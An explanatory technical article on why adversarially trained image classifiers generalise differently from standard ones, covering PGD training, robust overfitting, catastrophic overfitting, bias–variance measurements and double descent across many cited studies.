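# Why adversarial training generalises differently from standard training, and how far bias–variance and double descent explain it

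## What are standard and adversarial training, and which differences between them need explaining?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training algorithm sets these numbers using a large collection of pictures with known labels. The aim is generalisation, which means correctly labelling pictures that were not used in training. Neural networks generalise well, but anyone with access to a network's weights can compute a change to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the network return the wrong label. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. Adversarial training, one of the strongest known defences, trains the network on adversarial examples instead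 of the original pictures.

Adversarial training is a partly effective defence, but it also changes how the network generalises, mostly for the worse and in ways that few people would have expected from the usual theories of learning.

### The two objectives

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x when its parameters are θ, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the true label y. With n training examples, standard training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small:

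minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Adversarial training puts a maximisation inside the sum:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

*Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Yu, Yang et al., 2021) shows the standard and adversarial training objectives side by side, and they differ surprisingly little. The adversarial objective gives each example its own perturbation δᵢ, limits the perturbation's size to a radius ε, and leaves the label unchanged. When ε = 0, it reduces to the standard objective.

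The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of δ, and the choice of norm determines what kind of attack the network trains against. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may shift every pixel at once by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the perturbation's Euclidean length, so the attacker can make small changes to many pixels or larger changes to a few. A common setting for small colour images is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Pixel intensities run from 0 to 255, so this allows a shift of up to eight levels per pixel.

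Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that this nested form describes both attack and defence. The inner maximisation attacks a given network, and the outer minimisation trains a network to withstand the attack.

### Finding the worst perturbation

No practical method solves the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an ℓ∞ attack runs as follows:

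1. Pick a random starting perturbation δ with every coordinate between −ε and ε.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign at each pixel shows whether raising that pixel's value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α · sign(gradient).
4. Project back into the permitted region. Any coordinate that has gone past ε returns to ε, and any that has gone below −ε returns to −ε.
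5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The procedure is called "descent" although it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. In their basic setup, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, took ten steps of 2/255 inside a radius of 8/255. A pixel that starts at zero change and always moves the same way reaches the limit after four steps, and the other six let pixels reverse direction as the gradient changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the older fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of full size ε without the random start.

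Once PGD has produced a perturbed picture, training proceeds as usual by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at that picture and taking a step that lowers the loss. This step needs justification because the worst perturbation itself depends on the weights. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a valid descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues instead rely on the observation that the adversarial loss decreases during training.

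The weights change after every step, so PGD has to run again each time training reuses a picture, and the network never has a fixed set of inputs to memorise. Fitting the training set is also more demanding than in standard training, because the network must label every training picture correctly even after PGD has perturbed it.

The error rate under PGD is also only a lower bound on the true worst-case error, because PGD finds a bad perturbation but is not guaranteed to find the worst one. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that attacks which rely only on gradients will not do much better than PGD, because runs from different random starts tend to end at similar losses. This is a reason for some confidence in measured robust errors, but it is not proof, and each measurement applies only to the particular attack used.

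### A case with an exact answer

For linear models the inner maximisation has a closed form, and it is worth deriving because so much of the theory rests on it. Take a linear regression with prediction x·θ. A perturbation δ shifts the prediction by δ·θ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a δ of Euclidean length at most ε can shift it by at most ε‖θ‖, and it reaches that limit when it points exactly along θ or exactly against it. The attacker chooses whichever of the two directions takes the prediction further from y. The absolute error therefore grows from |y − x·θ| to |y − x·θ| + ε‖θ‖, and the worst-case squared loss is

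(|y − x·θ| + ε‖θ‖)²

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) bases its analysis on this ℓ2 case. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves the same formula for an attack in any norm, with ‖θ‖ measured in the dual norm. For an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

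For example, suppose θ = (3, 4), which has Euclidean length 5, and the model predicts 2 when the true value is 2.5. The ordinary squared loss is 0.25. An ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.1 adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the error, which raises the loss to 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with the same ε adds 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, which raises the loss to 1.44.

Classification works in much the same way. Let the labels be −1 and +1, and call y(x·θ) the margin, which is positive when the model is right and large when it is confidently right. Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + e^(−margin)), which falls as the margin rises, so the worst attack reduces the margin as far as possible, to y(x·θ) − ε‖θ‖. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this for ℓ∞ attacks, where a single gradient-sign step finds the exact worst case. For ℓ2 attacks, it means that the model is robustly right on an example only if the example lies further than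 ε from the decision boundary.

Expanding the squared-loss formula gives the ordinary loss (y − x·θ)², the term ε²‖θ‖² and a cross term 2ε‖θ‖·|y − x·θ|. The term ε²‖θ‖² is the penalty used in ridge regression to keep weights small. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) describes ℓ2 adversarial training as similar to ridge regression, and ℓ∞ adversarial training as similar to the Lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Adversarial training differs from an ordinary weight penalty in logistic regression, where ε‖θ‖ is inside the loss. Its effect therefore fades once the model classifies an example with confidence, while an ordinary weight penalty still applies. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the most significant difference.

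Deep networks overfit more under adversarial training than under standard training. Linear models would suggest the opposite, because in them adversarial training is a kind of regularisation, a technique that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that a deep network can keep its output constant around each training point while giving different outputs at different points, but a linear model cannot. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with a set of points that a straight line separates easily. When each point is surrounded by a small square representing its ℓ∞ ball, the line cuts through some of the squares, so a boundary that avoids them all has to bend. The training objective does not specify where that boundary should run near points outside the training set.

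### Three facts, two kinds of data

The loose claim that adversarially trained networks generalise worse covers at least three separate findings. Distinguishing them requires two error rates, which Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) define formally in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Clean error is the probability that the model mislabels an unperturbed input. Robust error is the probability that some perturbation within the allowed radius causes the model to mislabel the input. Robust error can never be lower than clean error, because the allowed perturbations include zero, which leaves the input unchanged.

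| Fact | Data | What the comparison is between |
|---|---|---|
| Robust generalisation gap | Attacked | Test examples and training examples, same model |
| Robust overfitting | Attacked | Later and earlier moments of one training run |
| Clean-accuracy cost | Clean | An adversarially trained model and a comparable standard one |

The robust generalisation gap is robust test error minus robust training error. Standard training also leaves a gap on clean data, but it is usually modest. Schmidt and colleagues noticed that a network could fit an entire training set under attack and then do far worse on attacked test images.

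In robust overfitting, robust test error falls for a while during adversarial training, then rises while robust training error continues to fall. In the run that Rice and colleagues use to introduce the effect, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, robust test error was 43.2% at its lowest and 51.4% when training ended. Practitioners of standard training seldom worry about this and train for as long as they can, because test error tends to fall slowly or level off.

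The drop in clean accuracy is the extra error that an adversarially trained model makes on test inputs no attacker has altered, compared with a similar model that had standard training.

The literature does not distinguish these differences very clearly. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, use "generalization gap" for the difference in clean error between robust and standard models, which is the loss of clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) also concerns clean test error. Yu and colleagues use "generalization gap" for the difference between a near-zero training error and a large error on clean test data. A reader who assumes the phrase always means the same thing could easily think a theory of one effect explains another.

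These effects can occur separately. Stopping training at the best moment rules out robust overfitting by definition, but the robust generalisation gap may still be wide. With unlimited data the gap would close, since training and test error would coincide, but clean accuracy might still be lower than with standard training. In the linear formula, the ε‖θ‖ term does not shrink as the number of examples grows, so it keeps pulling the weights away from the values that would be best for clean inputs.

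### Bias and variance

The older of the two accounts on trial comes from classical statistics. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and training one model on each. For a given input x with label y, let f(x) be the prediction of one such model and f̄(x) the average prediction over all of them. Then

mean of (y − f(x))² = (y − f̄(x))² + mean of (f(x) − f̄(x))²

The left side is the mean squared error. On the right, (y − f̄(x))² is the squared bias, which measures how far the models' average prediction is from y, and the remaining term is the variance, which measures how much their predictions vary around that average. The equation holds because y − f equals (y − f̄) + (f̄ − f), and when this sum is squared and averaged, the cross term is zero because f̄ is the average of f.

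Suppose three models, trained on three different samples, give the true label of some picture the probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer is 1. The average prediction is 0.6, so the squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16. The models differ from their average by 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the variance is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. The mean squared error computed directly is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49)/3 = 0.22, which is the sum of the two. Averaging the three models' outputs would remove the 0.06 and leave the 0.16 exactly where it was. (With many classes the same calculation runs over every class's output and adds up the results. Yu and colleagues call the squared quantity simply "bias".)

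All this is arithmetic, but the bias–variance *trade-off* is a further claim that experiments could refute. According to this claim, more complex models have lower bias and higher variance, so test error follows a U-shaped curve as complexity grows. Error is high for models that are too simple, lowest somewhere in the middle, and high again for models flexible enough to fit noise. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun et al., 2019) summarises the conventional wisdom about models past the bottom of the U as "larger models are worse."

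Yu and colleagues set out two plausible but conflicting predictions for adversarial training under the classical account. If adversarial training is a form of regularisation, as the linear formula suggests, bias should rise and variance should fall. If it makes the decision boundary more jagged and complicated, variance should rise and be the main cause of the extra error. Deciding between these predictions requires measuring bias and variance in real networks, which Yu and colleagues went on to do.

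### Double descent

By the middle of the 2010s, the bias–variance trade-off looked doubtful for neural networks even without an attacker. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes networks that fit their training images perfectly after the experimenters replaced the labels with random ones. On the classical view, models that flexible should also overfit badly on real labels, but they do not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the random-label result rules out one explanation, that the networks can in effect express only simple functions regardless of their parameter count. Such networks would have had a high training error on random labels, and these had almost none.

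Fitting the training set with zero or nearly zero error is called interpolation. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed a single curve of test error against the number of parameters that covers both the textbook account and the behaviour of neural networks. The left part of the curve is the familiar U, which rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model first becomes able to fit every training example. Beyond the threshold, test error falls again, typically to below the bottom of the U, and this second fall gives double descent its name.

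The peak is the easier part to explain. A model with barely enough parameters to fit the data can fit it in roughly one way, and Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that forcing such a model to fit even slightly noisy labels destroys its global structure. With many more parameters, many functions fit the data equally well, and how well the model generalises depends on which one the training algorithm picks. Belkin and colleagues argue that the good choice is the function with the smallest norm, roughly the smoothest one that fits the data, and that larger models contain smoother candidates. For neural networks, they conjectured that training favours such functions.

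People took double descent as the explanation for very large networks because it reconciled classical statistics with engineering practice. Classical statisticians had worked to the left of the peak, where adding parameters eventually raises test error, while engineers were working far to the right of it, where adding parameters lowers test error. But the explanation's reach was limited from the start. For a classifier, the peak occurs when the number of parameters is near the number of examples multiplied by the number of classes. By that count, ImageNet, with about a million photographs in a thousand classes, would need about a billion parameters, and Belkin and colleagues noted that many ImageNet networks had fewer.

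Nakkiran and colleagues then extended the idea by defining the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with close to zero training error. Longer training raises this number, as does using a larger network, so test error might fall, rise and fall again during one long run. They infer that stopping early helps only in a fairly narrow range of cases, near the threshold.

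Later papers play down double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) objects that the curve depends on measuring complexity by parameter count, and that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sees little mystery in the curve. He reproduces it with simple linear models and attributes it to a flexible model with a built-in preference for simple solutions.

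In adversarial training, the threshold relevant to double descent is the robust interpolation threshold, where the model stops being able to fit all the perturbed training examples. For a network of fixed size, Yu and colleagues place it at the smallest ε for which robust training error exceeds 2%. Double descent then seems to predict that a network more than large enough to fit its perturbed training set will be on the second descent, and that more training will not harm it. Linear theory gives this prediction some support. In a regression with more parameters than examples, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training with a small enough radius returns exactly the minimum-norm function that fits the data, the kind of solution Belkin and colleagues use to explain double descent.

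Robust overfitting is hard to reconcile with this, as Rice and colleagues said in 2020. After experiments with larger networks and the standard remedies for overfitting, they concluded that the difference between standard and robust training is "not fully explained by either classic statistics or modern deep learning," which allows for partial explanations. They based this conclusion mainly on robust overfitting, a year before Yu and colleagues published measurements of bias and variance in adversarially trained networks.

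## What happens when adversarial training is run for as long as standard training?

In standard training, researchers often pick a long schedule, such as 200 epochs (passes through the training set), and keep the final network. Rice and colleagues did the same with adversarial training, but for nearly half of the run, their network got worse at resisting attacks on new images.

### The learning curves

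The main run used a Wide ResNet-28-10, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, was 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. Robust test error was lowest shortly after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. It then rose, but the training error did not.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The table gives test errors in per cent for ℓ∞ training, with a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. The final errors are averages over the last five epochs.

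| Data | Network | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Clean error at the lowest point | Final clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PreActResNet-18 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

Late in training, clean error on the three smaller datasets fell slightly while robust error rose by six to eight points, so the networks got worse only on slightly perturbed images. If they were simply fitting chance patterns in the training set, we would expect clean error to rise too.

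ImageNet shows the largest rise, but the evidence for it is also the weakest. Rice and colleagues further trained robust models that another group had released, instead of training from scratch, and the final robust error varied with a standard deviation of almost nine points.

Training against ℓ2 attacks gave smaller rises on datasets of small images, such as from 28.4% to 31.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.2% to 26.4% on SVHN. On ImageNet, the ℓ2 figure rose from 63.0% to 94.8%, but the attack radius is unclear. The paper gives it as 76/255 in a table, 128/255 in the text and 3 in an appendix. A radius of 3 is the most plausible because the attack moved in steps of 0.5.

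### The learning rate

The timing of the turn on CIFAR-10 suggests that the drop in learning rate might cause it. Rice and colleagues therefore tried four gentler schedules on the smaller PreActResNet-18. One lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs over 500 epochs, one lowered it linearly, one followed a cosine curve, and one raised the rate before lowering it again. All four still led to robust overfitting, and their best networks were worse than the best network from the abrupt schedule.

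A likely reason is that lowering the learning rate lets the network settle into a better solution, which cuts robust error quickly, but also starts the overfitting, which takes longer to do harm. After an abrupt drop, there is a short period when the network has most of the benefit and little of the harm. When the rate declines gradually, the improvement and the overfitting overlap.

Keeping the learning rate high doesn't solve the problem either. When the rate fell only to 0.05, the lowest robust error was 49.3%, compared with 46.7% when it fell to the usual 0.01.

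Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, later isolated the effect of lowering the learning rate. Their networks did not overfit by the end of training without a drop in the rate. When they did lower it, overfitting began immediately, regardless of when the drop came, and larger drops made it worse. The low rate itself seems to matter, rather than the drop, because when Rice and colleagues started at 0.01 instead of 0.1 on SVHN, overfitting set in before any drop. Explaining why a low rate has this effect requires an account of training dynamics.

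### Early stopping and the race for better methods

If the best network appears halfway through training, the simplest remedy is to keep that one. This early stopping helped as much as a leading algorithm did.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, which trains on the clean loss plus a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on an image and on its perturbed version. They reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which people took as a substantial advance on plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues got 42.3% with plain PGD training by stopping it at its best point, using the same architecture and the same 20-step attack.

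TRADES benefited from early stopping, because its public code stops training at epoch 76, one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained it for a full schedule, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. So part of the field's apparent progress came from comparing methods at different points in training.

These "best" networks were chosen by their error on the test set, which makes that error look lower than it would be on new data. To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop. On the PreActResNet-18 this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, only 0.2 percentage points above the 46.7% for the network chosen with the test set.

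The near-tie with TRADES has held up fairly well. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared the two methods again on CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training reached a robust error of 48.2% when its training radius was slightly larger than the test radius, and TRADES reached 48.1%. With extra unlabelled images, TRADES led by somewhat under one percentage point.

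### What the other remedies did

Early stopping avoids robust overfitting but does not explain it. The other remedies are more informative because each rests on an idea of what overfitting is. Rice and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 with the PreActResNet-18, so the robust test errors below (in per cent) are comparable with each other but not with the larger network's 43.2%.

| Remedy | Lowest | Final |
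|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Pseudo-labelled extra images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

(The paper prints the ℓ2 difference as 55.2, a slip for 8.8. An appendix gives the final ℓ2 error as 51.4% but the difference as 8.8, which fits 55.2%.)

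Weak weight penalties left the overfitting in place, while strong ones removed it but made training and test error equally high. Weight penalties are the textbook remedy, and some intermediate strength should have reached the bottom of the U-shaped curve, but none did. In least-squares regression, early stopping and an ℓ2 penalty have closely related effects, so where one works the other should too. Here their results differed by more than eight points. This is the hardest result in the table for classical theory to explain, although early stopping, which did work, is also a classical remedy.

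Cutout and mixup are modern methods for making training data more varied. Cutout blanks out a square patch of each picture, and mixup trains on blends of two pictures and their labels. With cutout, robust error still rose slowly during training. With mixup, it was noisy but mostly kept falling, so mixup reduces robust overfitting somewhat. But the final mixup network had higher error than the early-stopped network on both attacked and clean pictures (23.3% against 18.2% on clean pictures). Combining either method with early stopping gave almost no improvement over early stopping alone.

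Rice and colleagues had more success when they added 500,000 images with pseudo-labels, which are labels guessed by an ordinary classifier. The learning curve became roughly flat, as expected under the usual view that overfitting comes from too little data. But robust test error still fluctuated over a range of almost ten percentage points after training error had settled. Choosing a good checkpoint gave a robust test error of 40.2%, the only clear improvement over early stopping alone among the methods tested.

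Wider networks did better overall but overfitted as well.

### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

PGD training takes about ten times as much computation as standard training, so many researchers have tried to train against a single-step attack instead. This can cause a different failure with a similar name, catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD collapses to nearly zero, often within one epoch, while the network still resists the single-step attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that robust accuracy (100% minus robust error) fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch on CIFAR-10.

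A single-step attack works only if the gradient at the starting point is a good guide to the loss a full ε away. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches to see what happens when this condition fails. Between two successive saves, the cosine of the angle between the single-step direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two were now unrelated. Robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The training attack no longer worked, so the network was in effect getting standard training.

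The training loss barely changes when robustness collapses. Pan measured both along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by about 70% or more, so the loss does not steer the weights back. With a training method designed to keep the running average robust, resetting the weights to that average whenever validation robustness dropped prevented the collapse in every run where Pan tried it. Resetting failed with plain single-step training.

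Rice and colleagues tell the two failures apart by running PGD on the training images. A network with catastrophic overfitting fails on these as well as on new images, because it has learned to resist only a weak attack. If the network resists PGD on the training images but fails on new ones, the problem is robust overfitting.

They also produced both failures with the same single-step method. With a step of 10/255, the network collapsed despite a random starting point meant to prevent this. At 7/255 it did not collapse, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. Many of the remedies that *SORA* (2026) reviews, such as added noise and adaptive step sizes, work by changing the attack, but robust overfitting occurs even when the attack is sound.

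Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, saw robustness fall and later recover in a five-layer network under single-step training, and called this double descent. The network was small and the test set had only 1,000 images, so the result is weak evidence on whether robust overfitting in large networks would reverse.

### When robust overfitting is strong and when it is weak

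Later experiments show that the size of the effect depends heavily on how the network is trained. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, using a Wide ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice, robust accuracy fell from a best of 44.1% to a final 37.2%. With Muon, a newer optimiser, it fell from 46.7% to 43.8%. With sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm, it stayed level at 46.1% and 46.2%.

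So SAM's last network beat SGD's best one. None of the remedies from 2020 had achieved this without early stopping. The advantage did not carry over to a vision transformer, where SAM again stayed level at about 28%, but SGD reached 31.0% before falling to 26.2%, so stopping SGD early was still better. On ImageNet, when training used a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, SGD fell from 22.2% to 8.4%. Yan and colleagues still recommend early stopping.

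Robust overfitting also depends on the training examples and their labels. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for CIFAR-10 training images that adversarially trained networks never learn. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks and found that, of the 50,000 images, there were 5,217 that no network had learned, even at its most robust epoch. When they trained on sets with a larger share of these images, robust overfitting got worse.

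They then trained networks to imitate the output probabilities of a robust "teacher" network. Robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points with a teacher that was confident about the hard images, and by 0.53 with one that was unsure about them. The two teachers were different published models, so they differed in more than confidence, but a comparison of many more teachers gave a similar result. Hard images cannot fully explain the decline, however, because Lee and Chung found only 1,697 of them for the Wide ResNet-28-10, the architecture whose robust error rose by 8.2 points in 2020.

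The perturbation radius bears most directly on the comparison with standard training, because adversarial training with a radius of zero is standard training. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained networks at radii from 0 to 10/255 and tested each at its own radius. They saw no robust overfitting at small radii and a great deal at large ones.

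It does not keep growing, though. Wang and colleagues went up to 20/255 and found that the effect peaked at around 10/255 and then shrank. They increased the number of attack steps along with the radius, so their curve mixes two changes. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, report a similar decline:

| Training radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the best |
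|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

The decline looks less impressive in light of the last column. Networks trained at large radii reach lower robust accuracy, and they then lose about the same fraction of it. The rise from small radii to 8/255 is therefore the firmer finding, and the one a theory of robust overfitting most needs to explain.

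## Does the bias–variance trade-off explain the gap?

Adversarial training should lower variance if it acts as regularisation, and raise it if it makes the decision boundary jagged. Yu and colleagues tested these two classical predictions by training networks at a series of radii and splitting their error on clean test images into bias and variance. As the radius grew, bias rose throughout, but variance rose and then fell, so each prediction held for only part of the range.

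### Adversarial training as regularisation

In linear regression, the term ε²‖θ‖² in the adversarial loss is already a penalty on large weights. Ribeiro and colleagues found conditions under which the cross term 2ε‖θ‖·|y − x·θ| becomes one too. Suppose that every input variable averages zero over the training set, that every y is positive, and that the weights are too small for any prediction to exceed its y. Then |y − x·θ| is just y − x·θ. Averaging over the training set removes x·θ, because the inputs average zero, and the objective becomes

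mean of (y − x·θ)² + 2εȳ‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖²

where ȳ is the average of y. The penalty now depends on the weights only through ‖θ‖, so the solution for an ℓ∞ attack is one that the Lasso would also give at some penalty strength. For an ℓ2 attack, the same argument leads to ridge regression.

When the assumptions fail, the match is only approximate, but it can still be close. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the weights from ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from the Lasso's. Unlike the Lasso penalty, the cross term grows with the size of the errors, which is useful in practice because noisier data automatically get a stronger penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound for ℓ∞ training in which a suitable radius does not depend on the noise level, whereas a suitable Lasso penalty does.

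Ridge regression and the Lasso pull all weights towards zero. This reduces variance, because models fitted to different samples become more alike, but it increases bias, because they all move away from the truth.

A similar argument works for non-linear classifiers. A two-class classifier divides the input space into two regions. Its robust error is its clean error plus the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within ε of the boundary. For a small ε, these inputs occupy a thin strip along the boundary, and in two dimensions the strip's area is roughly 2ε times the boundary's length. Adversarial training therefore penalises long boundaries. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) makes this exact by rewriting the adversarial problem as ordinary risk plus a "nonlocal perimeter", which measures the strip and gives more weight to regions with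 more data. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on this connection and cites results that relate adversarial training to mean curvature flow, which smooths a boundary by moving it fastest where it bends most sharply.

### The jagged-boundary picture

The strip argument concerns the whole population of inputs, but a training set contains only finitely many points. Where there are no training points, a long boundary does not raise the training loss. The boundary can therefore wind between small boxes around the training points, as Mądry and colleagues drew it. A different sample would put the boxes elsewhere, and the boundary would bend in other places. As ε grows, the boxes get larger and the boundary has to bend more to avoid them, so models trained on different samples should disagree more.

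Measurements of trained networks do not show much jaggedness. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, so the network behaves almost linearly near each image. They also penalised curvature directly during training and got about as much robustness as adversarial training gives. The curvature of the loss differs from the curvature of the boundary, but *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the boundary itself and found that adversarial training makes it more linear too, both between correctly labelled test images and near adversarial examples. The difference from standard training was smaller along random directions than along directions found by an attack.

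These are local measurements. A decision boundary can be smooth near every test image and still move considerably when the model is trained on a different sample, so variance has to be measured separately.

### Estimating variance from one dataset

Measuring variance requires several training sets, but CIFAR-10 has only one, of 50,000 images. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits it at random into two halves and trains a network on each. For any test image, half the squared distance between the two networks' outputs is an unbiased estimate of the variance. Subtracting it from the mean squared error gives the squared bias.

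For example, suppose the two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the right answer. The variance estimate is 0.4²/2 = 0.08 and the mean squared error is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13, so the squared bias is 0.05. Squaring the error of the average prediction, 0.7, would give 0.3² = 0.09, which is too high because the average of two networks still has half the variance of a single network.

A single test image gives a very rough estimate, so the method averages over the whole test set and several random splits. Yang and colleagues used three splits, and so six networks, for each setting. To check the estimates under standard training, they compared results from two separate parts of the data, which differed by 0.6% for bias and 3% for variance.

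### What Yu and colleagues found

Yu and colleagues applied this method to Wide ResNet-28-10 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 20/255. They reported four regularities:

1. Bias rises steadily with the radius.
2. Variance rises and then falls.
3. Variance peaks near the robust interpolation threshold, where the network stops being able to fit all its perturbed training images.
4. Bias makes up most of the error.

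The same pattern appeared with ℓ2 attacks, on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet10, a small dataset drawn from ImageNet. The curves also kept their shape when Yu and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

The usual radius of 8/255 is below the radius at which variance peaks. In a separate experiment at 8/255, networks with a width factor of about 4 or more could fit their perturbed training images, and the Wide ResNet-28-10 has a width factor of 10. So in the setting that most papers study, a slightly larger radius raises both bias and variance, whereas ordinary regularisation would lower variance.

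### High bias at zero training error

On the textbook view, bias comes from a mismatch between the data and the functions a model can represent. A straight line fitted to a curve has high bias and high training error because it cannot follow the points. A model flexible enough to pass through every point should have low bias and high variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) quotes the classic statement of this idea, "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance."

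Adversarially trained networks break this rule. They can be flexible enough to label every perturbed training image correctly and still have a large clean test error, most of which is bias. Networks trained on different halves of the data tend to make the same mistakes on new images, so those mistakes can't come from the chance makeup of one training sample.

However, a large bias is not unique to adversarial training. Yang and colleagues found that bias was usually larger than variance in standard training too. They also found that variance rises and then falls as a network gets wider, while *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* reports that both bias and variance decrease with width. So the textbook trade-off had already failed for ordinary neural networks. Adversarial training differs in that bias keeps growing with ε, even while the network still fits its training set.

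### Which simple models behave the same way?

Yu and colleagues used their four findings to test simpler models of adversarial training. A model that produces different curves is probably missing something important.

They first ran two experiments with random noise. In one, they added fresh Gaussian noise to the images throughout training, as in randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. The bias and variance curves resembled those of adversarial training. In the other, they added noise to each image once and trained on the saved results, which did not reproduce the first three findings. In both experiments the network was trained on noisy images and tested on clean ones, so that mismatch alone does not explain the pattern. A more likely explanation is that fresh noise makes the network give the same label throughout a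 neighbourhood of each image, while with saved noise it can fit just one noisy version.

Yu and colleagues also tested the box picture in two dimensions. They drew 20 training points from a square of side 2, labelled them by which side of the diagonal they were on, and left a small gap between the classes. They then trained a small network at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.5. The gap keeps each point's two coordinates at least 0.18 apart, and shifting both by ε can change their difference by 2ε, so the diagonal is safe for every possible point only up to a radius of about 0.09. Past that radius, the boundary may have to bend around particular training points. Two networks trained on different samples had very different boundaries, and variance kept rising with ε. The jagged-boundary argument therefore holds in this two-dimensional example, but the result doesn't match the image networks, whose variance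 eventually falls.

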